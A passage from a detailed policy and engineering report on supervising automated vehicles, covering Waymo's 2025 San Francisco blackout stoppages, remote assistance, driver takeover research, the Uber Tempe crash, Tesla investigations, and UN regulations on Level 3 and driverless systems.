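Hundreds of self-driving taxis stopping at once can obstruct a city. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo says its taxis treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. As the blackout went on, requests piled up, and taxis stood waiting for answers at junctions and in traffic lanes.

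A city supervisor told a hearing in March 2026 that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, which KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes as lasting two minutes or more. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its taxis had entered the blackout zone between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. Several accounts treated the number of stoppages as a number of taxis and reported more than 1,500 stranded. The taxis made about one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, though some of the stops may have happened away from those signals.

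At least three taxis got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the city's transport authority. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles, and first responders had to move two more. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5.46 p.m. about a taxi blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m.

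Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the software in the cars. He has a point, since Waymo could have paused the service hours earlier. But the software also let taxis wait in places where they blocked the road. Engineers could give the request a deadline:

`G( ask → F[0,30]( answered ∨ out_of_the_way ) )`

If nobody answers within 30 seconds, the taxi must already be somewhere harmless by then. It can meet that deadline more easily if it asks before it reaches the junction.

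Waymo apologised for its poor communication with the city. It updated the whole fleet to give the vehicles information about regional power cuts and help them cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. It also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. It declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic or how many staff it had added, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the changes are enough. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several of its taxis stalled in traffic again in November 2026, when heavy rain flooded the city's streets.

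### Asking somebody elsewhere

Some automated cars can signal the person in the driver's seat to take over, but an empty taxi has to contact somebody elsewhere. In remote assistance, a worker looks at what the car's sensors show and answers a question or suggests what to do, while the car still drives itself. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car from a distance.

The delay comes from the network, the wait for a free worker, and the time the worker needs to understand the scene. Waymo puts the network delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 mph travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal to a remote driver but hardly at all to someone advising a stationary taxi. During the blackout, the problem was the wait for a free worker.

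Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A hypothetical example shows how suddenly such a team can fall behind. If each taxi sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, 25 assistants are busy on average. Suppose 800 taxis also each meet a dark traffic signal every two minutes. If they request help at one in five of these signals, they occupy another 40 assistants, for a total of 65, and the team can just about cope. If they request help at one in four, the total needed rises to 75. Requests then arrive faster than the team can answer them, and the queue grows. It stops growing only when enough taxis are standing still and no longer sending new requests.

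An authority could test for this by simulating a blackout across the whole fleet with a realistic number of assistants. It would need to know how often cars request help, but none of the seven companies that answered a Senate inquiry in early 2026 disclosed that figure. Waymo's confirmation requests date from its early deployment, when it had far fewer vehicles, so the authority would need to repeat the test as a fleet grows.

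More assistants would not help if the cars couldn't reach them. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the mobile network also failed and cut taxis off from their base. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS that the taxis could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. Waymo attributed the problem to the overload. Both may have happened, and either way a car needs a safe response when no assistant answers.

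Every company also told the Senate inquiry that its vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions from remote assistants. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which ran the inquiry, doubts this because of a federal investigation into a Waymo incident. Markey planned a bill that would set standards for remote assistants' location and qualifications, network delay, and reporting.

California's tightened rules require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials order vehicles out of an area electronically, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.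 Remote drivers need a special permit. Remote assistants needed one too in the first draft, but the final version requires only an ordinary driving licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Both groups must meet training standards.

The 30-second limit responds to a failure during the blackout, when a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. But the limit applies only to people who telephone the company, not to taxis waiting for an answer, which are in a separate queue. Three days after the provisions took effect, Waymo vehicles were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for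 major events and emergencies.

### Checking whether the certification still applies

Waymo's requests for confirmation depended on quick answers, which stopped coming on 20 December. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that an autonomous system check such assumptions while it operates. They call this self-certification, although the system assesses whether it is still within the bounds the regulator approved and does not issue itself a new certificate. If it is leaving those bounds, it acts to keep the problem from getting worse.

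For this, the system needs a safety model, which lists the assumptions and limits from the original safety case, and a self model, which describes the system's own parts and how they should behave. For example, if a sensor should report 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, the software can classify the sensor as faulty and stop relying on it.

In a worked example, an unmanned aircraft must send its status to its operator at least once a second, which in temporal logic is `G F[0,1] send_status`. If the antenna is damaged, the aircraft's self model records that it no longer works. A monitor detects that the aircraft can't meet the requirement and alerts the decision-making agent. The agent checks whether the antenna can still send even if it can't receive, then looks for another way to communicate. If there is none, the aircraft may have to make an emergency landing. Engineers could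 verify this behaviour with a model checker by letting any part fail at any time.

For driverless taxis, the safety model might include the assumption that an assistant answers within 20 seconds. If the average wait exceeded that, the company's software could stop sending taxis into the blackout zone and have those already inside park before the next junction. Each taxi would also need a regular signal from base, so that it could treat a missing signal as a failure.

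The proposal would at first require engineers to write the monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents. The researchers also point out that current certification often assumes a fixed set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand. Self-certification only partly avoids this problem, since somebody still has to write down each assumption.

Monitoring also depends on correct facts. A sensor that has lost its calibration but still reports on time is harder to detect than one that reports late. After the Cruise collision, a monitor checking the assumption "nobody is under the car" would have found no violation if it relied on the car's own mistaken perception of the scene.

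An authority could ask the manufacturer to list every assumption in the safety case and state how the car checks it, how quickly, and how often the check fails. If the car doesn't check an assumption, the manufacturer would have to provide other evidence for it or choose a response that is safe even if the assumption is false. If Cruise had been required to explain how its cars would check that nobody was underneath before pulling over, its engineers might have found the problem before the collision.

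## Handing control to a human driver who may not be attending

Unlike a driverless taxi, a privately owned self-driving car usually has somebody in the driver's seat who could help when the software can't handle a situation. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues described the usual arrangement, in which responsibility passes to the human if the car has a failure in a dangerous situation or faces a safety dilemma. How well that works depends heavily on what the human was doing a few seconds earlier.

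### Supervising and standing by

Suppose a car on a motorway is following a van that swerves to avoid a stationary lorry. At Level 2, the supervisor has to notice that the car isn't braking for the lorry and apply the brakes. At Level 3, the software has to brake, and the fallback user may be reading.

A supervisor can fail by looking away, or by watching a lorry get closer and expecting the car to brake. A fallback user can fail by being asleep, by taking too long to respond, or by grabbing the wheel at once and steering into the next lane without checking it. Even an excellent fallback user cannot help if the software misreads the road and issues no transition demand.

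The law also treats the roles differently. UN Regulation No. 171 states that driver assistance systems never replace the driver, so the driver remains responsible for the vehicle. But drivers don't always know which role they have. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists confusion about the car's current mode among the common problems with Level 2 systems.

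### From the alert to steady control

A takeover begins with an alert. A driver typing on her phone hears it and looks up. She puts the phone down and moves her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedals. She also has to work out why she has to take over, which lane she is in and what is beside her. Then she steers or brakes, but her driving may take a while longer to become steady.

These stages overlap, so her hands can reach the wheel before she understands the scene. Researchers usually stop timing at the driver's first intervention. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, define takeover time as the time from the alert, or from a critical event on the road, to that intervention. In several of the experiments they reviewed, turning the steering wheel two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way counted as an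 intervention, and a startled driver can do either without having looked in a mirror.

Steering may also be worse for a while after a takeover. When people steer, their eyes guide their hands, and automatic steering breaks this link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid obstacles. Drivers using automatic steering looked further ahead than those steering manually, but after taking over they strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision.

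### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The experiments reported 520 average takeover times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly. The table shows how the average takeover time changed.

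| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of by display only | −1.41 s |

(The results for closed eyes and for the type of alert come from five or fewer experiments each.)

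Using a phone slows a driver's takeover mainly because it occupies the hands. A driver reading from a mounted screen is only slightly slower than one with nothing to do. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever a takeover might be urgent. They found no consistent effect of age on takeover time.

Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, because they use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. This makes average takeover times hard to interpret, and it may partly explain why takeovers averaged 2.80 seconds from Level 3 and above but only 2.14 seconds from Level 2. A short takeover time can be a bad sign, since several experiments found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

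Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers. Twenty-six people in a driving simulator either read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car prompted them to drive. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control at a simulated 70 mph, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading were slower and varied more. The slowest person might well have been quicker in an emergency, but a design based on the average would have given that person far too little time. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) makes this point and urges designers to consider the whole range.

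Real takeovers are probably slower than the published averages. Only five of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. In 92 of the experiments, the same people took part in several conditions, and practice makes people faster. The owner of a reliable car might go months between urgent requests to take over. The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their results cannot show how much time is safe.

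### Watching the hazard and hitting it

Researchers at Volvo Cars had 106 of the company's employees each supervise a car on a test track as it followed another car at 70 km/h, steering itself almost perfectly (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). After half an hour, the car in front swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds ahead.

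In the first experiment, 30 people received brief instructions and no reminders to watch the road, and the car was programmed to brake by itself. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, one of them for almost 40 seconds. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other 76 people had more detailed instructions, and their car reminded them to look at the road but did not brake for the obstacle. Sixty of them also attended a training session, where they were told that the car would not detect some objects. The reminders kept everyone in the second experiment from looking away for more than eight seconds, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the obstacle.

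Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help. In the last experiment, nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't have to. Many of those who crashed said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. Their trust in the car averaged about 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others.

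Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to see the hazard and also understand that they need to act. The evidence for this is good but a little less clear-cut than their summary, which says that all 21 drivers who crashed had their eyes on the obstacle. In the last experiment, about 38% of those who crashed had glanced away at some point in the final five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. The participants also knew they were in a test, and some thought that hitting the obstacle would probably not be dangerous. With only 76 drivers, the true crash rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%, though even 19% is high for people who had been told to supervise.

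### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the software. The NTSB reconstructed the collision in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted her path correctly. It did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms, so the warning sounded and the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before hitting her at 39 mph.

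The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and relied on the operator to catch the software's mistakes. A few months earlier, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

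The legal consequences fell mainly on the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

### Tesla's supervisors

Millions of privately owned Teslas have driver-assistance systems that the driver must supervise. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems, and for years Autopilot monitored drivers mainly by sensing slight force on the steering wheel.

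NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 until April 2024 and reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the car hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of these for at least ten. NHTSA found that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged and that Autopilot's warnings did not keep them engaged. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a system they could use almost anywhere.

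These crash counts don't include the hazards that Autopilot drivers noticed in time, so they don't give a failure rate like the one from Volvo's test track. But they show that the same kind of failure happens on public roads.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts and stricter checks by software update. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were adequate, because some updated cars had crashed and drivers could turn off part of the remedy. In October 2025 it began investigating reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and entered the wrong lane, including whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. In March 2026 it stepped up another investigation, into crashes in glare, fog and dust. According to NHTSA, the software in those crashes either failed to detect that the cameras' view was impaired or gave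 no warning until just before impact.

A driver can pass a steering-wheel check without paying attention, but the check can also be hard to pass. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla owner says it is sometimes hard to prove that his hands are on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows lane changes and speeds up to 130 km/h.

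If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the system to brake as hard as necessary or swerve, without waiting for the driver. If the system can't continue for some other reason, such as roadworks, bad weather or a failed sensor, it issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over.

After the demand to take over, the system keeps driving and may slow down. It must make the alert more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once. The system should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², and it stops the car wherever the risk is lowest, which may be in its current lane.

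At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop. If the system knows about an event in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. That means at least 524 metres away, unless the car slows down first. If the event is unexpected, the system issues the demand as soon as it detects the event. At a distance of only 200 metres, the car would reach the event in under six seconds, so it has to slow down on its own.

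The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, must have confirmed availability within the last 30 seconds. Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the last confirmation, at 130 km/h. If the system uses all the time it has, events run as follows:

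| Time asleep | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 s | The system treats the driver as unavailable and gives a warning |
| 45 s | It issues a transition demand |
| 49 s | The alert becomes more insistent |
| 55 s | The automatic stop may begin |
| 64 s | The car is stationary |

The car has driven about 2.1 kilometres by then with nobody able to take over. That is acceptable only because the system can still drive. (A camera that detects closed eyes could start the sequence much sooner.)

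Several provisions distinguish touching the controls from being ready to drive. When a driver takes the wheel in response to a demand to take over, the system may hand over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors. It may not then switch to a Level 2 system, which could leave the driver thinking that the car was still steering. It must also turn off films and games on the car's own screens as soon as it issues the demand. It can't turn off a phone in the driver's hand, although that is the distraction that adds more than a second.

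The handover process has a gap because it starts only when the system demands that the driver take over. Manufacturers declare which types of situation will trigger a demand, and the system has to detect them. More data from real roads would help authorities check this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system, which would have to share the information with other authorities within 14 days.

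### Why the two safeguards don't multiply

An authority that certifies a Level 3 system needs to know how often the driver responds too late and the automatic stop also fails. Suppose takeover times have a median of 3 seconds and follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This gives a long tail of slow responses. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.6, the chance of taking longer than ten seconds is:

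`P(T > 10) = 1 − Φ( ln(10/3) / 0.6 ) = 1 − Φ(2.01) ≈ 0.022`

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. About 2.2% of drivers are late. These values are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the spread. With the same median and a standard deviation of 0.8, 6.6% of drivers are late.

The curve is also least reliable for the slowest drivers, who matter most. It implies that only about one driver in three million takes longer than a minute, but anyone who is sound asleep might. If 1% of drivers are asleep, they add about one percentage point to the share who are late. Simulator data from alert volunteers would not reveal this, however much is collected.

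Now suppose that the automatic stop fails once in 100 uses. A manufacturer might multiply 0.022 by 0.01 and claim that both safeguards fail in only one demand out of 4,500. As with the two sensing systems that Mobileye proposed, multiplying works only if the failures are unrelated. Low sun on a wet road with temporary lane markings could defeat both, because the glare that keeps the driver from understanding the scene also hides the markings from the car's cameras. Suppose one demand in 500 comes in a scene like that, and that each safeguard then fails half the time:

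| Situation | Share of demands | Driver late | Stop fails | Both, as a share of all demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun and temporary markings | 0.2% | 50% | 50% | 0.050% |
| All others | 99.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.019% |
| Total | 100% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.069% |

The driver and the stop each fail as often overall as before, but they now fail together about once in 1,440 demands, three times as often as multiplying their failure rates would give. Ordinary testing could easily miss this. A trial with 1,000 demands would include the difficult scene only about twice and would probably record no double failure.

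If an authority knows nothing about how the failures are related, it can conclude from the two rates only that both fail together in at most 1% of demands, since the stop fails no more often than that. To justify a lower figure, the manufacturer would have to look for and stage scenes that are hard for both the driver and the car.

The regulation lets the driver take over during the automatic stop, so a driver who wakes up confused could interrupt a stop that is going well. The regulation's attentiveness check reduces this risk, but a confused driver who is looking straight ahead could still pass it.

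### Measuring readiness

A driver-monitoring camera can track where a person is looking, how often they blink and which way their head is turned. This helps detect sleep and long glances at a phone, and the Volvo experiments show that reminders based on gaze change what drivers do. But the drivers who watched the rubbish bag until they hit it would have passed a gaze check. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* adds that people's minds tend to wander when driving is monotonous, as it often is when they only supervise.

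Researchers can find out what drivers noticed by asking them afterwards. In *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024) tracked people's eyes in a simulator, then gave them a surprise test on the billboards they had passed. A car that has three seconds to hand over control doesn't have time to test its driver this way.

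Another approach is to predict how long a driver will need to take over. Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula to their 520 average takeover times. It gives 2.15 seconds for an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible alert and a driver busy with a hands-free visual task. If the driver is holding the device and also has to consider other cars, the figure rises to about 3.3 seconds. A car could use such a formula to demand a takeover earlier when the driver is holding a phone. However, the formula predicts the average for a group, and an individual driver may be much slower.

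In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues built models of drivers from simulator recordings, giving each probability a range because the data were limited. They then used a model checker to calculate how distraction affected the drivers' behavior. The calculation is exact for the model, but the result is only as reliable as the recordings and would not cover a kind of inattention that never occurred in them.

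Engineers can prove something stronger if the requirement doesn't depend on the driver:

`G( demand → F[0,12]( driver_in_control ∨ stop_started ) )`

The software alone can guarantee that, within 12 seconds of every demand to take over, either the driver is in control or the automatic stop has begun. It does this by starting the stop if the driver hasn't responded in time. The regulation sets an earliest time for the stop but no general deadline, so the manufacturer or the authority would choose the 12-second limit. A proof of this guarantee does not show that the stop will succeed, or that a driver who is "in control" understands the situation.

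### Whether to build Level 3 at all

Waymo decided early on not to hand control to a human at short notice. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had dropped the idea while it was part of Google, after filming employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones in its test cars at up to 56 mph. Critics of Level 3 automation argue that a person who has had nothing to do for an hour is the wrong person to call on when the software runs into difficulty. As automation improves, the driver gets less practice and has less reason to stay alert. Victor and colleagues concluded that either the automation should not rely on the driver, or the driver must clearly understand that it only assists.

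There is a reasonable defence of Level 3 systems under Regulation No. 157. The most worrying evidence, from Volvo's test track, Tempe and Tesla, comes from people who had to notice a hazard unprompted while the software did nothing about it. A Level 3 car has to brake for the hazard itself. It drives only on roads with no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, and it gives the driver at least ten seconds' notice to take over unless something serious has failed. If the driver sleeps through the demand or otherwise doesn't respond, the car stops, which is much better than a collision at full speed.

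Critics can answer that if the car can always reach a safe state without the driver, it hardly needs one, and the manufacturer might as well build a Level 4 system. The disagreement is about how safe the stop is. Regulation No. 157 accepts a stop in a live motorway lane, where somebody may hit the car from behind. If 100,000 cars each issued one demand a week and 2.2% of drivers were late, about 2,200 cars a week would stop automatically. That might be tolerable if most reached a hard shoulder, but probably not if most stopped in a lane. The best reason for having a fallback user is that such stops are rare when drivers respond promptly.

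Manufacturers have not settled the matter. In 2021, Mercedes-Benz became the first to get a system approved under the regulation. It paused the system in January 2026 when it updated the car that offered it, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. General Motors plans to sell a car in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road.

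The case for Level 3 seems sound where the car can leave the lanes carrying traffic before it stops and most handovers are planned. It is weak for any system that needs a prompt human response to avoid a crash. A Level 2 system that drives so well that its supervisor's attention lapses has the same weakness, and manufacturers sell far more of those than Level 3 systems.

### What to credit, and whom to hold liable

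For a Level 3 system, an authority should give the human no credit for avoiding a collision in the first ten seconds after the system demands that the driver take over. The safety case has to hold even if the driver is asleep. The authority can reasonably credit the driver with reducing the number of automatic stops, based on response rates measured in customers' cars after months of use.

In a Level 2 system, the human is the only protection against hazards that the software doesn't handle. The manufacturer should have to show how often ordinary owners notice those hazards after the system has driven faultlessly for a long time. If more than a quarter of them don't, as on Volvo's track, the manufacturer should have to improve the software or limit the system to a narrower range of roads, rather than rely on instructions in the manual.

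Liability follows a similar division in principle. According to RDW's *ALKS*, the Dutch vehicle authority's page on automated lane keeping, the driver is ultimately responsible for an assistance system and the manufacturer for an automated one. But courts can divide the blame even at Level 2. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had reached down for his phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

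A driver's legal responsibility during a transition depends on the country. German law lets the driver of a Level 3 car turn away from the road but requires them to take over without undue delay when the system asks, or when it is obvious that they must. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into force in 2027, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for the way the car drives. This protection lasts through the transition period and ends when the period does, even if they haven't taken over.

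Regulation No. 157 requires the car to record its interactions with the driver, so investigators can usually establish who was in control at the moment of a crash. But that record could lead to an unfair result. If a driver takes the wheel six seconds after a demand to take over, and a second later steers into a car she hasn't had time to notice, the record will show that she was driving, and most people would probably blame her. A legislature could avoid this by keeping the manufacturer at least partly liable for a fixed period after each handover, perhaps ten seconds, unless the driver did something plainly reckless. Manufacturers would then have a financial reason to design cars that issue the demand earlier.

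## What approval authorities require, and where formal proof fits

Liability gives a manufacturer a reason to be careful, but it takes effect only after a crash. An approval authority can act earlier by keeping an ADS off the road until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe. Countries differ in how much the manufacturer has to show and in whether anyone checks it before the vehicle carries passengers.

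### Approval before sale, recall after it

The EU, Britain and Japan use type approval, in which the manufacturer submits a sample vehicle and a file of documents to an authority, such as Germany's KBA. The authority, or a testing company it has appointed, examines both. If they meet the regulations, the manufacturer may sell vehicles of that type, though the authority can withdraw approval later.

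American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and they do not need federal approval before putting them on sale. The standards apply to features such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none of them covers how well an ADS drives. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Manufacturers usually recall vehicles themselves before NHTSA orders them to, as Waymo did over school buses.

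Recalls are an awkward way to enforce traffic law, because the states write the traffic rules and NHTSA deals with defects. To use its recall power, NHTSA has to show that a violation is dangerous as well as illegal. That is easy when a self-driving taxi drives past children getting off a school bus, but it would be much harder if the taxi kept stopping in no-parking zones.

Type approval might not have prevented the school-bus violations, because the fault Waymo reported came with a software update. An authority that had approved the earlier software would have caught the fault only if Waymo had to submit the update and the new tests included a bus with its stop arm out.

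### Two UN texts with different dates

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body known as WP.29, adopted two sets of rules for ADS. Their content is largely the same, but they belong to different treaties. The first is UN Regulation No. 185, as numbered in the final changes to the draft (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). It belongs to a 1958 agreement whose parties recognise one another's type approvals. The second, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The EU, Britain and Japan have joined both agreements, while the United States, Canada and China have joined only the 1998 one.

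The June vote established the Global Technical Regulation at once, but no manufacturer has to follow it until a country adopts it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A party that decides it can't do so gives its reasons in writing.

Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives them six months to do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* mistakenly put entry into force roughly one month after the vote. According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the Regulation gives countries a common framework for issuing their own approvals, so it won't by itself open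 the roads to driverless vehicles.

Manufacturers will probably have to start without official guidance on what the rules mean. WP.29 is due to discuss a guidance document in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The document adds no obligations, but it covers practical matters such as how to structure a safety case and when to report an incident. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a plan for at least two rounds of amendments to the rules themselves, with final drafts due by January 2029.

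### What the manufacturer has to show

Under both texts, the manufacturer argues in a safety case that the system is acceptably safe. Neither text sets a single performance figure that every ADS must reach (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale.

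An automated driving system (ADS) must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls this principle central. The draft guidance has each manufacturer explain how it applies the principle and does not presume that any method is better than another, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. One company could compare its crash rate with that of good drivers, while another could compare how soon its software and a careful driver would brake in each of several hundred scenarios. A fleet might pass the first comparison and fail the second, because a low crash rate can hide one situation that the software handles badly.

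The rules on driving itself are broad. According to *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), a summary written for a law firm, the ADS must obey traffic rules, avoid collisions and respond appropriately to normal driving, critical situations and its own failures. When it leaves its ODD, it must reach a mitigated risk condition, usually a stable stop. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that SAE International proposed guidance under which every ADS must then aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules on the way, whether or not it relies on a fallback user.

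The clauses on fallback users already look incomplete. GlobalAutoRegs lists changes that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council requested in October 2026. If the time for a handover runs out and the user is not "suitably engaged", the ADS would have to abandon the handover and bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. Users would count as engaged only if they were in a position to work the controls, looked at several relevant areas and responded appropriately to the transition. When the handover starts, the car would also have to suspend any films or games it offers, as Regulation No. 157 already requires of motorway systems.

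The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding how to address them and checking that the remedy worked. Auditors examine these procedures. Evidence about the vehicle itself comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A June 2026 proposal would require manufacturers to document the limitations of each simulator they use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

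After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report serious incidents, but some incidents may go unreported. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International noted in April 2026 that the text required no report when a vehicle stopped in an unsafe place, provided it had reached its mitigated risk condition. On that reading, a taxi that made a controlled stop across the entrance to a fire station might never appear in the statistics.

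It is also unclear whether traffic violations that hurt nobody would have to be reported. Under proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Clarification on reporting of unreasonable risks to safety*, a performance problem would be reportable if it affects the driving task and results from events that present an unreasonable risk or go beyond the expected variation. Driving past a school bus would surely qualify, but rolling slowly through a stop sign might not unless someone noticed that the whole fleet was doing it.

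The European Commission wants regulators to watch for near misses and risky driving as well as crashes. It tested possible measures on American driving recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure in the published summary was the distance to the vehicle in front. It scored 0.883, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Such measures would warn an authority before anyone is hurt, but a distance measure would not flag a car that illegally passes a school bus while leaving plenty of room.

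### How each country treats traffic law

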